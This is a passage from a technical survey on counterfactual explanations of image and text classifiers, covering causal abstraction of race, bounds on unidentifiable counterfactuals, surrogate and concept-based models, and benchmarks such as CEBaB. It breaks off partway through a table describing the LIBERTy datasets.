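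*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) reviews several replies that try to replace race with something easier to change. Greiner and Rubin proposed studying the perception of race, which an experimenter can alter, for example by changing the name on a résumé. Mossé and colleagues object that this raises the same problem again, because how people perceive race is closely connected to how they perceive names and schools. Weinberger proposed treating names and similar features as signals of race, not parts of it. Mossé and colleagues respond that if every such feature is only a signal, race consists only of appearance and ancestry, a view that critics such as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject.

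Their own solution uses two causal models at different levels of detail. Suppose a bird has learned to peck at red objects. A detailed model contains shades such as crimson, scarlet, cyan and turquoise, while a simpler one contains only red and blue. Changing an object from red to blue necessarily changes its shade, so a single graph containing both color and shade would violate modularity. Separate models avoid this problem. The simpler model is a valid summary, or causal abstraction, if every change from a shade of red to a shade of blue has the same effect on the bird.

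Mossé and colleagues treat race in the same way, as a summary of more specific facts such as ancestry, appearance, name, education and social position. Changing a person's race means changing some of these facts enough to change the summary. Names can therefore be part of race, as the critics insist, and race can still be a cause. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) also describes abstraction as key to studying racial discrimination causally.

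The solution works only if different ways of changing the specific facts have roughly the same effect, which has to be tested. In a 2004 experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, résumés with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university, on a résumé would also change the race an employer is likely to infer, but could easily have a different effect on callbacks. If the effects differ widely, there is no single answer to how the employer would have responded if the applicant had been Black.

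An investigator must also decide which facts to hold fixed, because causal abstraction does not determine them. In the US Supreme Court case *Bostock*, an employer had fired a man for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both comparisons change the employee's sex, but the first holds fixed the sex of the people he is attracted to, while the second holds fixed that he is gay. Mossé and colleagues argue that choosing between such comparisons is partly a moral judgment, and that their framework makes the choice explicit.

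An investigator studying a face classifier can at least check whether the choice matters. Suppose we ask whether the network would still have classified a woman as young if she had been a man. The generator can produce several male versions of her, with and without makeup and with different hairstyles. If the output is the same for all of them, the question has a clear answer for that network. If it varies, the explanation should name the features that made the difference, much as Dash and colleagues reported the effect of pale skin rather than race.

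## Do the data and the graph settle the answer?

If everyone agrees on the concepts and the arrows between them, and there is plenty of data, an investigator can calculate how a change would affect people in general, but often not how it would have affected one particular person. An arrow shows that one concept affects another, but whom it affects depends on the equation behind the arrow, and different equations can fit the same data. The choice of equations matters only when the changed concept affects other concepts. In Bjøru and colleagues' model, adding gray hair to a face changes no other concept, so the choice makes no difference.

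### Two models that disagree about one man

*From Black-box to Causal-box* (Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example in which smiling affects whether a person's cheekbones look high. Cheekbones look high on 60 percent of people who are smiling and 30 percent of people who are not. A classifier returns "attractive" if a person is smiling, has high cheekbones, or both. It calls a smiling man with high cheekbones attractive. Whether it would still have done so if he had not smiled depends only on whether his cheekbones would still have looked high.

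Two causal models fit these percentages. In model A, one factor determines how cheekbones look in a smiling face, and an independent factor determines how they look in a face at rest. The man's photograph gives evidence only about the first factor, so his probability of having high cheekbones at rest is 0.3, the same as for people in general. In model B, high cheekbones always require a certain bone structure, which 60 percent of people have. With that structure, cheekbones always look high in a smiling face, but in a face at rest, they look high only if the person also has another factor, which half of people have. This again gives 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percent, for faces at rest. But this man must have the bone structure, so his probability is 0.5.

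An experiment would not distinguish the two models. If a researcher told a random half of a crowd to smile, both models would predict high cheekbones for 60 percent of that half and 30 percent of the others. To tell the models apart, the researcher would have to know how the same face would look at the same moment with and without a smile. A second photograph a minute later helps only if nothing else that affects the cheekbones, such as the lighting, has changed, and no such photograph can be taken for a change of age. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah, 2023) cites a theorem that even complete experimental data do not, in general, determine counterfactuals.

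The full range of possible answers follows from dividing people into four kinds. Model C is a third model that fits the data:

| When a person has high cheekbones | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Only when smiling | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Only when not smiling | 0.12 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Never | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| **Answer for the smiling man** | **0.3** | **0.5** | **0** |

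In the data, the shares of "always" and "only when smiling" add up to 0.60, and the shares of "always" and "only when not smiling" add up to 0.30. The man belongs to "always" or "only when smiling", so the answer is the share of "always" divided by 0.60. That share is at most 0.30, and it can be 0 because there may be no one who would have high cheekbones both when smiling and when not smiling. The data therefore allow any answer from 0 to 0.5.

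In general, let p be the probability of the value that the investigator observed, given its actual causes, and let q be the probability of the value in question under the changed causes. Then

max(0, p + q − 1) / p ≤ answer ≤ min(p, q) / p

Here p is 0.6 and q is 0.3.

The range can widen when an effect passes through several concepts. Zhou and Sun (2026), in *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records*, use the same 0.6 and 0.3 for the first step of a two-step chain. In the second step, the outcome has a probability of 0.8 if the middle variable is present and 0.2 if it is absent, which on its own would allow answers from 0 to 0.25. When the cause, the middle variable and the outcome were all present, the probability that the outcome would have occurred without the cause can be anything from 0 to 0.625. Zhou and Sun prove that, if the noise terms are independent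 and the investigator has observed every variable, the extreme values at each step can occur together in one model, so both ends of the range are attainable.

### Assumptions that make the answer unique

One way to settle the answer is to assume more about the equations. If smiling never makes anyone's cheekbones look lower, then nobody has high cheekbones "only when not smiling", which leaves only model B and an answer of 0.5. LEWIS relies on the same kind of assumption, that a better credit history never turns an approval into a refusal. Data can refute such an assumption, for example if high cheekbones turned out to be rarer among people who smile, but cannot confirm it, because models A and C fit equally well.

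Zhou and Sun show that the assumption also gives the smallest causal effect that the data allow when all the concepts are yes-or-no and all are present, as they are for the smiling man. Under this assumption, the probability that smiling makes the difference for him is 0.5, whereas under the other models it can be as high as 1.

For a numerical concept, such as a bank balance, the assumption concerns the noise. In the earlier loan example, the equation was balance = 0.3 × salary + u, and an applicant with a u of $2,500 would have got the loan on a salary of $85,000. Suppose that positive and negative values of u are equally common at every size. Then these equations fit the same data:

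balance = 0.3 × salary + u, for salaries below $80,000

balance = 0.3 × salary − u, for salaries of $80,000 or more

The applicant's u is still $2,500, but on $85,000 the balance would now be $23,000 instead of $28,000, and the lender's total would be $200,000 instead of $225,000. The black box would have refused the loan. Each model gives one definite answer, and the two answers are opposites. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023) make this point with a similar pair of models in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*. We know from experience, not from the data, that the second set of equations is an absurd account of how people save.

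Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues give a condition that excludes it. The answer is unique if the noise is a single number, is independent of the concept's causes, and always raises the concept's value (or always lowers it), whatever the causes are. Each person then keeps the same percentile. Someone whose balance is higher than that of 60 percent of people earning $75,000 would, on $85,000, have had a higher balance than 60 percent of people earning that much. Data can supply both distributions, so they determine the answer. Several common forms of equation meet the condition:

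| Form | Equation |
|---|---|
| Additive noise | f(causes) + u |
| Location-scale noise | f(causes) + s(causes) × u, with s always positive |
| Post-nonlinear | g(f(causes) + u), with g always increasing |

Being able to solve the equation for the noise doesn't settle the answer, because the absurd loan model also allows this. Measuring the noise u in cents instead of dollars changes none of the answers, but any such conversion has to be the same whatever the causes are. The absurd model fails this condition because it reverses the sign of u only for higher salaries. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) studies what has to stay the same across causes when an equation does not always rise or always fall with the noise.

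### Why pictures are harder

The residual of a photograph consists of thousands of numbers, so there is no single way to rank faces and give each one a percentile. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that when the noise has more than one dimension, fitting the data no longer guarantees a unique answer, and they give a general method for building rival models. For example, if the noise consists of two independent numbers that each follow the same bell curve, a plot of many draws forms a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation about its center. A rival generator could rotate the noise for old faces but not for young ones. It would produce the same collections of young and old faces as the original generator, but would pair each young face with a different old face than the original does.

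This matters for systems such as Deep SCM, which learn their equations by fitting the data. Even with a perfect fit, the generator may have replaced this woman with a different older woman instead of aging her. Training the generator to leave the rest of the picture unchanged discourages such swaps but does not prove that only one answer remains. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman therefore propose estimating the largest error a learned model's counterfactuals could contain. In their tests, the estimate was negligible for a model whose answers were known to be unique, and gave informative limits on the error for a synthetic model whose answers were not.

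*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* replaces percentiles with a requirement that the generator turn noise into images by optimal transport, which roughly means moving the whole collection of points as little as possible. In one dimension this keeps the points in order, and in many dimensions it can still make the answer unique. However, Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference*, point out that researchers must impose this condition during training and cannot add it to a finished image generator. Running such a generator in reverse always produces some noise for a photograph, but without a causal model, nothing guarantees that it is the noise abduction should have found.

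### Leaving the equations open

If nobody can defend one set of equations, the investigator can use a partially specified SCM, which keeps every set that fits, and report the range of their answers. This is practical for concepts with a limited number of values, because each value of the noise can stand for a complete rule, as in the gray-hair example. *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim, 2021) shows that a finite list of noise values, each standing for a rule, is enough to reproduce every counterfactual that any model with the same graph could give.

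A concept with v possible values whose causes have m combinations has vᵐ rules. Gray hair has two values and its causes have four combinations, so it has 2⁴, or 16, rules. Hair color with five values would have 5⁴, or 625.

The data give far fewer facts than there are rules. For gray hair, they give the share of gray-haired people in each of the four groups by age and gender. The probabilities of the 16 rules must also add up to 1, so there are five equations for 16 unknown probabilities. The solutions form a many-dimensional shape with flat sides and corners, and the highest and lowest answers to a counterfactual question occur at corners.

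*Causal computations in Semi Markovian Structural Causal Models using divide and conquer* (Bjøru, Cabañas and colleagues, 2025) describes how to find the corners. At a corner, at most m × (v − 1) + 1 rules have a positive probability, because that is the number of independent equations. The method therefore selects that many rules, removes the others, solves the equations for the selected rules' probabilities, and keeps the solution if none is negative. It then tries the next selection.

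The cheekbones example has four kinds of people but only three equations, so the method removes one kind at a time. Removing "always" gives model C, and removing "only when not smiling" gives model B. Removing either of the other two kinds would require a negative probability. These two models are therefore the only corners, and their answers, 0 and 0.5, give the same range as before.

For gray hair there are 4,368 ways to keep five of the 16 rules, which a computer can check easily. The five rules that Bjøru and colleagues chose for their fully specified model are one of these sets. With a third yes-or-no cause, the method would have to keep nine of 256 rules, and there are about 11 quadrillion ways to do that. In *Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds*, Zaffalon, Antonucci and colleagues (2023) prove that causal inference of this kind is NP-hard even for graphs with at most one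 path between any two variables, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. They and Zhang and colleagues both offer approximations. Approximate intervals can be too narrow, making the answer look more certain than it is, because a search that tries only some of the models can miss the extremes.

Researchers have also relaxed the assumptions behind the intervals. Bjøru, Cabañas and colleagues extend their method to a graph in which a hidden factor affects more than one concept. Rossetto and Antonucci (2026), in *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming*, calculate intervals without a full causal graph, using only the partial order of causes and effects that the question implies. This could help where people dispute an arrow, such as the one from gender to smiling. But dropping the graph can only widen an interval, because the partial order rules out fewer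 models than the full graph does.

### Narrow intervals for faces

Bjøru and colleagues used the divide-and-conquer method on the CelebA classifiers. The table compares the results from their chosen equations with the intervals from all the equations that fit the graph and the data:

| Change | Chosen equations | All equations that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Making the woman in the opening example old | 0.121 | 0.121 to 0.138 |
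| Making people old, average for those classified as young | 0.972 | 0.970 to 0.973 |
| Adding makeup, average for young women without it classified as unattractive | 0.410 | 0.401 to 0.442 |

The formula for the cheekbones explains the narrow interval for the woman. Subtracting its lower end from its upper end gives

width = (the smallest of p, 1 − p, q and 1 − q) / p

When the observed value is very common, 1 − p is tiny and so is the width. Almost no young women have gray hair, so the probability that this woman would have had it if she were old must lie between 0.074 and 0.075. From the totals, the probability that she would have worn glasses lies between about 0.051 and 0.068. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the glasses, because slightly more young women wear glasses than have gray hair.

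The interval for the average for making people old is narrow partly because the older face alone was nearly always enough to change the output, so the equations seldom matter. The interval for makeup is wider, probably because pointy noses and arched eyebrows are much more common among young women than gray hair is.

The interval for a group can be narrow even when the intervals for its members are wide. Among all smiling people in the cheekbone example, exactly 30 percent would have high cheekbones without the smile, whichever model is correct. But the probability is anywhere from 0 to 0.5 for a smiling person who has high cheekbones, and anywhere from 0 to 0.75 for one who does not. As one probability rises, the other falls, so the average stays the same. The interval of 0.401 to 0.442 for makeup may therefore be much too narrow for any particular woman.

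### Rare observations

For the young man with gray hair, p is 0.004 and q is 0.226, the shares of young and old men who have gray hair, so the formula gives an interval from 0 to 1. Enough old men have gray hair that all the gray-haired young men could have it if they were old, but enough old men lack it that none of them might. The chosen equations gave him a probability of exactly 1 of having gray hair if old, while other equations that fit the same photographs give exactly 0. Bjøru and colleagues warn that two models can in this way produce opposite explanations that both appear certain.

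Abduction matters most for unusual people, but its usefulness is limited because the answer for them can come almost entirely from the choice of equations.

The choice is sometimes easy. Gray hair rarely turns dark again with age, so an investigator can exclude the rules under which it does. That assumption narrows the young man's interval, which ran from 0 to 1, to the single value 1. It also fixes the woman's probability of gray hair at 0.074. The other rules that Bjøru and colleagues excluded matter only for questions that change a person's gender.

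Weaker knowledge can also narrow the range of possible answers. In a five-variable example from Zhou and Sun, the probability that removing a cause would have prevented an outcome lies between 0.200 and 1.000. Assuming that the removal could not have made the outcome worse lowers the upper end to 0.800. Assuming the same about the intermediate variables lowers it further, to 0.452. The lower end stays at 0.200, so these assumptions only limit how much an explanation can attribute to the cause.

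### What to report when the interval is wide

Bjøru and colleagues suggest that the midpoint of a narrow interval may be a reasonable approximation. The midpoint of a wide one would only conceal the disagreement. The explanation should give both ends, along with any further assumption that would narrow them. For the smiling man it could read as follows:

Without the smile, the classifier would have output "unattractive" with a probability between 0.5 and 1. If smiling never makes cheekbones look lower, the probability is 0.5.

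It should also give the output for each possible combination of descendants. The investigator can find these outputs by running the black box, without relying on the disputed equations. The classifier would have returned "attractive" if the man's cheekbones had still looked high and "unattractive" if they had not. The reader then knows how the classifier behaves, and that the uncertainty is about how the man's face would have looked.

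Even a wide interval can be enough for a decision. If an investigator presents only changes that work with a probability of at least 0.9, a change qualifies when the lower end of its interval is at least 0.9 and fails when the upper end is below 0.9. Only an interval that starts below 0.9 and reaches or passes it is inconclusive. Intervals can also rank causes. Zhou and Sun simulate an industrial reactor that shuts down after a cooling fault and a problem with its feed. Repairing the cooling would have prevented the severe shutdown with a probability between 0.67 and 0.97, and correcting the feed with a probability between 0.12 and 0.22. These intervals don't overlap, so the cooling fault mattered more in every model that fits the data and the graph.

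These intervals are calculated as if the percentages in the data were exact. Sampling error can make them much wider when the relevant group is small. In a US health survey of 5,530 adults, Zhou and Sun looked at the 42 people who had a history of heart disease, a poor diet, no recreational exercise and the most serious category of high blood pressure. The estimated probability that such a person would not have been in that blood-pressure category without the heart disease was between 0.508 and 0.974. Allowing for sampling error widened this to between 0.166 and 1.

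The intervals also do not cover mistakes in the graph or the generator. The interval for the woman in the opening example is 0.121 to 0.138, but the correct probability could still be 1 if StarGAN did not age her face enough.

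## Does the model have to be copied or rebuilt before it can be explained this way?

The intervals in the previous section reflect uncertainty about the causal model. The black box adds none, because an investigator can run it on any picture. Hwang and colleagues, who devised the cheekbone example, still argue that the type of black box matters. They prove that observational data never determine a unique counterfactual answer for a model that classifies directly from pixels, and they propose building models that classify from concepts instead. Other researchers keep using the black box but explain a simpler copy of it.

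### A theorem about classifying from pixels

Hwang and colleagues consider an investigator who has many cases, each with its concept values, picture and classifier prediction. Different combinations of a causal model, an image-forming process and a classifier can fit these cases. The researchers call that type of classifier causally interpretable for a counterfactual question if all the combinations that fit give the same answer to it.

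In one example, a factor that makes people smile also affects the photograph in some other way. Suppose the factor is a good mood, which also relaxes the forehead. One classifier returns "attractive" for a smile, and another returns it for a relaxed forehead. The two features always occur together in the data, so the classifiers agree on every photograph. But if a smiling man had not smiled, his mood would have been the same, so his forehead would still have been relaxed. The first classifier would then have returned "unattractive" and the second "attractive".

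The theorem extends this result to every concept and every causal graph. A picture is a descendant of all the concepts it shows, and the data do not determine exactly how it would have looked if one of them had been different.

### When classifying from concepts is enough

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts from the picture and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Even then, there isn't always a unique answer to what the model would have said had a concept been different. The classifier in the cheekbone example used only concepts, and the data were still consistent with any probability from 0 to 0.5.

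Hwang and colleagues prove exactly when the answer is unique. Let T be the concepts that the classifier uses, W the concepts that the investigator changes, and ND(W) the concepts that are not descendants of any concept in W. The condition is

T ⊆ W ∪ ND(W)

In words, the classifier must not use any descendant of a changed concept, unless the investigator sets that descendant too. A classifier that uses only smiling and gender meets this condition for a question about smiling. The man's cheekbones might have looked different without the smile, but this would not have affected the output. The answer is then

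P(ŷ under do(W = w′), given x) = Σ over t of P(ŷ given t, with W set to w′) × P(t given x)

where t is one possible combination of values for the concepts in T. Suppose the classifier returns "attractive" for all women and for anyone who smiles, and a photograph of a smiling person leaves a 10 percent chance that the person is a woman. Without the smile, the probability of "attractive" is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.1. The formula contains no concept noise, so the investigator can skip abduction. It also requires only a list of the descendants of smiling, not the full causal graph.

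But leaving out descendants can make the classifier less accurate. With three concepts (gender, smiling and cheekbones), there are seven ways to choose which to change. A classifier that uses all three gives a unique answer for five of them. The exceptions are changing smiling alone and changing smiling together with gender, because the cheekbones could then change as well. A classifier that uses only smiling and gender gives a unique answer for all seven. In general, adding concepts to a classifier never increases the number of questions with unique answers, but it doesn't always reduce it. For example, smiling does not affect age or hair color, so the classifier can use both without losing unique answers to questions about smiling.

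Hwang and colleagues tested this on BarMNIST, a set of 60,000 pictures of colored digits, some with a bar at the top. The digits 5 to 9 usually have a bar and the digits 0 to 4 usually do not, because the digit affects the bar. Digit and color are correlated, but neither affects the other. The label depends on all three, and the researchers flipped a tenth of the labels at random. They trained four models and compared the estimated counterfactual predictions with the true ones, which they knew because they had written the equations:

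| Concepts used | Accuracy | Unique answer if the digit changes? | Unique answer if the color changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar, digit and color | Highest | No | Yes |
| Bar and digit | In between | No | Yes |
| Digit and color | In between | Yes | Yes |
| Digit only | Lowest | Yes | Yes |

For the most accurate model, the estimate for a change of digit had a large error because the researchers could not tell from the data whether the bar would have changed too. The estimates for a change of color were correct for all four models. According to the equations, leaving out the bar lowers the best possible accuracy only from 90 percent to about 85 percent, because the digit predicts well whether there is a bar.

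On CelebA, a model that used only smiling and gender would consistently have given people a higher attractiveness score had they smiled, whereas models that also used cheekbones or an open mouth often would not. Hwang and colleagues point out that the consistent increase agrees with common sense, but it adds little evidence that the answers are right. Their classifier was linear, so smiling had a single weight and had to move everyone's score in the same direction.

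### Running the black box on new pictures

The theorem assumes that the investigator has only a record of the black box's predictions. In the framework of Bjøru and colleagues, the investigator can also run the black box on synthetic pictures. A picture of the man with a relaxed forehead and no smile would distinguish the two classifiers that agreed on all the data.

The proof of the theorem makes clear how much this helps. It splits the unknown quantity into two factors:

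P(ŷ under do(change), and x) = Σ over x′ of P(ŷ for input x′) × P(x′ under do(change), and x)

Here x is the actual picture and x′ is a picture that might have resulted from the change. The first factor is the classifier's output for x′, which the investigator can find by running h. The proof depends entirely on the second factor, which describes how the actual and counterfactual pictures are related. Data cannot determine this factor, but it involves only the causal model and the generator.

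This part of the result still applies to an investigator who can run h, because no number of runs will show whether the man's forehead would have stayed relaxed. If the generator removes the relaxed forehead along with the smile, both classifiers return "unattractive", and the investigator wrongly concludes that the second one relies on smiling. The problem affects even gray hair, which has no descendants among the listed concepts, because the picture depends on it. Bjøru and colleagues get a single answer only by assuming a particular causal model and generator.

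The argument for replacing the black box is weaker. Hwang and colleagues write that such models "fundamentally lack the structure needed to answer counterfactual questions", but the missing structure is knowledge about faces and photographs, which a different classifier would not supply. The question of what would have happened to the cheekbones does not arise for a classifier restricted to smiling and gender, but only because that classifier does not use them. If a bank or a hospital already uses a model that responds to such features, the question remains, and the investigator can report an interval for the answer.

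### Training a copy of the black box

*DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) needs no generated inputs. It trains a second model, called a surrogate, to imitate the black box's score. The surrogate is a causal model over the concepts, with the score as its last variable. The researchers supply the causal graph, which can come from experts or a causal discovery algorithm.

A neural network takes the original input and produces one noise term u for each concept. The surrogate then calculates the concepts in causal order:

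logit(concept) = b + logit(u) + Σ over its causes of weight × logit(cause)

The logit converts a probability into a number that can take any value, so the effects can be added. The equation for the score has the same form but no noise term. The surrogate is trained to match the black box's score, predict the concepts correctly, and keep the noise terms independent of one another. To enforce independence, another network learns to distinguish real sets of noise terms from sets in which each term comes from a different case. If it cannot distinguish them, the terms are independent as far as it can detect.

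Abduction therefore takes a single run of a network, with no equation to solve. The action step is the usual one. The difference between the new and old scores is the concept's effect. Moreira and colleagues call this a total effect, but they also write that the other concept predictions stay fixed in the last step. Taken literally, that would leave out any effect through the concept's descendants.

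The tests used photographs of birds, where the black box detects warblers, and transactions from an online retailer, where it detects fraud. The birds had seven concepts, including bill shape, and the transactions had six, including "suspicious device" and "good customer history". Fraud analysts labeled 2,643 transactions by hand, and a model trained on some of those labels supplied the rest.

In one version of the surrogate the weights are the same for every case. In another, a network sets them separately for each case, using the noise terms and the black box's own score. Fidelity is 100 percent minus the average difference between the surrogate's score and the black box's:

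| Black box | Surrogate with fixed weights | Surrogate with weights for each case | Ordinary network trained to imitate the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, neural network | 94.3% | 98.8% | 96.3% |
| Fraud, neural network | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.9% |
| Fraud, decision trees | about 92% | 99.4% | 90.8% |

The version with separate weights has the highest fidelity, but it receives as input the score it is supposed to imitate. The figures for birds also look better than they are, because only 12.6 percent of the photographs show warblers. If the black box's average score is close to that share, a surrogate that always returned 0 would have a fidelity of about 87 percent.

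High fidelity is also not evidence that the causal graph is right. With no arrows between the concepts, the version with separate weights reached 98.6 percent fidelity for birds and 99.4 percent for the fraud network, almost the same as with the best graphs.

The main objection to using a copy is that the explanation describes the copy rather than the original model. Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Concept Graph Models*, point out that a surrogate can match a black box's predictions without making them in the same way. Fidelity measures whether the two agree on actual cases, as the smile and forehead classifiers did on every actual photograph, but a counterfactual is about a changed case.

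Moreira and colleagues' results show that this can happen in practice. They compared two surrogates for the same fraud network, both with a fidelity above 90 percent and no arrows between the concepts. In one, removing a given concept had nearly the same effect on every transaction, while in the other the effects ranged from −1 to 1. The two surrogates cannot both be right about how the fraud network responds.

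Moreira and colleagues reply that a surrogate also copies the black box's biases, so its explanations should reveal them. That holds only if the listed concepts account for everything the black box does, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

A surrogate is still useful when a generator would be hard to build. For example, "suspicious device" is a judgment based on many details of a transaction, and it is not obvious which ones a generator should change to make a device look trustworthy.

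### Building a model out of concepts

Dominici and colleagues avoid the copying problem by making the causal model part of the classifier. In a causal concept graph model, the concepts and the label are variables in one graph. An encoder computes a noise term for each variable from the picture. The model then predicts the variables in causal order, each from its noise term and the values of its causes. Researchers can supply the graph, or the model can learn it during training, which removes weak arrows and penalizes loops.

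The investigator answers a counterfactual question by carrying out abduction, action and prediction inside the model. These steps use the equations that produced the original prediction, so there are no others to choose from.

Like the graphs of language models described earlier, this graph represents how the model makes predictions, not how the world works. The two models that Dominici and colleagues trained on CelebA are almost equally accurate (78.2 and 78.4 percent), but their graphs differ. The first model learned its own graph, which has an arrow from "attractive" to "wearing lipstick". The second used a graph from a causal discovery algorithm, in which the arrow points the other way. Adding lipstick can therefore change "unattractive" to "attractive" in the second model but never in the first. Each answer is exact for its own model, but neither is evidence of how a different classifier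 would respond to lipstick.

The loss of accuracy was small in these tests. The model with a learned graph was 0.1 percentage points less accurate than a black box on pictures of simple shapes, 1.3 points on CelebA, 1.5 on the small photographs in CIFAR-10, and 1.9 on a synthetic table. These figures average over the concepts and the label, so the loss for the label alone could be larger. Moreira and colleagues found a much larger drop in performance when they trained ordinary concept bottleneck models to replace their black boxes. With the false-alarm rate set at 5 percent, the share of warblers detected fell from 79.1 to 67.3 percent, and the share of frauds from 63.4 to 47.5 percent.

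In return, users can correct the model while it is running. When a user replaces a concept's wrong value with the right one, the concept's descendants are updated too. In a test on CelebA with deliberately distorted inputs, correcting seven concepts raised accuracy on the remaining variables by about 15 points. Users can also stop one concept from affecting another by holding every concept on the paths between them constant. The remaining effect was zero in all four datasets, as the design guarantees. This could remove an unwanted influence, such as that of gender on a hiring decision.

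Dominici, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose another design, which answers three kinds of question. They illustrate it with an X-ray of a knee that shows bone spurs and a narrow joint space:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the grade of arthritis? | Grade 2 |
| How would the absence of bone spurs affect it? | It would still be grade 2 |
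| Why is it not grade 1? | It would be grade 1 if the joint space were not narrow |

To answer the third question, the model generates a second set of concept values that is close to the original but should lead to the requested label. These sets did so in 96 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. The model took at most a few seconds to generate them, while some search methods needed hours on bird photographs with 118 concepts. Its classification performance was close to a black box's.

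However, the design has no causal graph over the concepts. The second question changes one concept and holds the others fixed, and the third is a nearest-input search over concepts. If bone spurs narrowed the joint space, the answer to the second question would leave out that effect. By Hwang and colleagues' criterion, that answer is a valid structural counterfactual only if the classifier uses no descendants of the changed concept.

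Training a model to produce these explanations also changes how it classifies. In one test, color was strongly correlated with the label but irrelevant to it. Changing the color had an average effect of 0.17 on an ordinary bottleneck model's predictions, but only 0.02 on the new model's. Dominici and colleagues attribute the difference to the training, which favors changing as few concepts as possible and so encourages the model to rely on the decisive ones. The new model is better, but its explanations would not have revealed that the old one relied on color.

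Both designs change a concept's value inside the model, not the photograph the model receives. If a woman had worn lipstick, the encoder would have processed a different photograph and might also have produced a different value for her age. Even with a concept-based model, an investigator would again need a generator to find out how the model would have classified that photograph.

### Choosing between the three

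| | Run the original on generated inputs | Explain a copy | Build a concept-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it requires | A causal model, a generator and permission to run the original | Labeled concepts, a causal graph and the original's scores | Labeled concepts and a new model; sometimes a causal graph |
| What is certain | The original's output for each generated input | How closely the copy matches the original on the cases tested | How the new model responds when a concept changes inside it |
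| What remains in doubt | Whether the inputs show what would have happened | Whether the copy responds to changes as the original does | Whether its arrows match the world |

An applicant who was refused a loan needs an explanation of the system that made the decision, and building a better system does not provide one. Running the original system is the most direct approach, provided that someone can justify the causal model and the generator. A concept-based model makes more sense for a system that is not yet in use, especially if users need to correct its concepts and the loss of accuracy is acceptable.

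An investigator could also use a surrogate alongside the original model. When there are too many possible changes to generate a picture for each, the surrogate can quickly estimate their effects, and the investigator can then generate pictures for only the most promising changes and run the original on them. If the surrogate is wrong about a change, the investigator may waste time on it or miss a good explanation, but every reported output will still come from the original.

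## How can an explanation be checked when the counterfactual never happened?

An explanation is hard to check even when it is based on the original model's own outputs, because no real photograph shows the woman in the opening example as an old woman. Measures of image quality can show that a generator usually makes the requested change, but not that a particular explanation is right.

Some researchers ask people to write the missing counterfactual. Others build an artificial world in which they know all the equations and record all the noise, so they can compute it. Both first need to define the effect that a correct explanation would give.

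### The causal concept effect

Goyal and colleagues defined the causal concept effect for a whole population of inputs. For a yes-or-no concept C, it is

E[h(x) under do(C = 1)] − E[h(x) under do(C = 0)]

where E stands for the average over inputs. In their example of the colored bars, the effect of color was 0. The definition assumes that an investigator can change one concept and leave the others alone. As Goyal and colleagues note, this is impossible if, for example, two concepts exclude each other.

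A local explanation needs the effect on a single input. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, define the individual causal concept effect as

h(x′) − h(x)

Here x is the actual input, and x′ is the input that the same noise would have produced after the intervention. If more than one x′ is possible, the first term is an average over them.

The model returns a probability for each class, so the effect is a list with one number per class. Suppose a network gives a woman's photograph a 10 percent probability of "old", and would give the correct older version a 40 percent probability of "old". The effect is +0.3 for "old" and −0.3 for "young". Unlike the probability of sufficiency, the individual effect captures changes like this one that are too small to alter the classification.

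### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

CEBaB is a set of restaurant reviews in which people wrote the missing versions. Abraham and colleagues took 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and asked crowd workers to rewrite them as if one aspect of the meal had been different. The aspects were food, service, ambiance and noise, and each could be positive, negative or not mentioned. With the rewritten reviews, the collection contains 15,089 texts. Five other workers labeled each aspect of each text, and five rated the text from one to five stars. A simplified example starts from the four-star review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter":

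| Change | Stars |
|---|---|
| Terrible lobster | 2 |
| Lousy decor | 3 |
| Friendly waiter | 5 |
| Noisy restaurant | 3 |

An investigator can find the individual effect of a change on a model that predicts the stars by running the model on both versions and subtracting. Abraham and colleagues did this for BERT, a small language model they had trained on the reviews. Changing the food from bad to good raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, close to the 1.84-star rise in human ratings. Changing the service from bad to good raised BERT's rating by 1.42 stars but the human ratings by only 0.98, so BERT gave service too much weight.

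They then tested whether explanation methods could estimate these effects without the rewritten reviews. A very simple method called matching did best overall. To estimate the effect of a friendly waiter, it finds a different customer's review that praises the service and agrees with the original on the other aspects, then compares the model's outputs for the two reviews. TCAV and most of the other methods did worse.

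In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023), Gat, Calderon and colleagues later had a language model rewrite the reviews. Its rewrites had an error of 0.32, where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.52 for the best matching method and 0.66 for matching with a random review. Matching was clearly less accurate, but it can be up to 1,000 times faster.

However, a human rewrite is only a guess at the real counterfactual. Workers were supposed to change one aspect and keep everything else the same, but a customer who had really eaten terrible lobster might also have had less patience with the waiter, or written a shorter and angrier review. A language model that makes the same kind of minimal edit will get a good score whether or not the customer would have written anything like it.

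### LIBERTy's artificial world

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid this problem by writing the causal model themselves. They built three datasets, with texts of 310 to 350 words on average:

| Text | What the model predicts | Concepts | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
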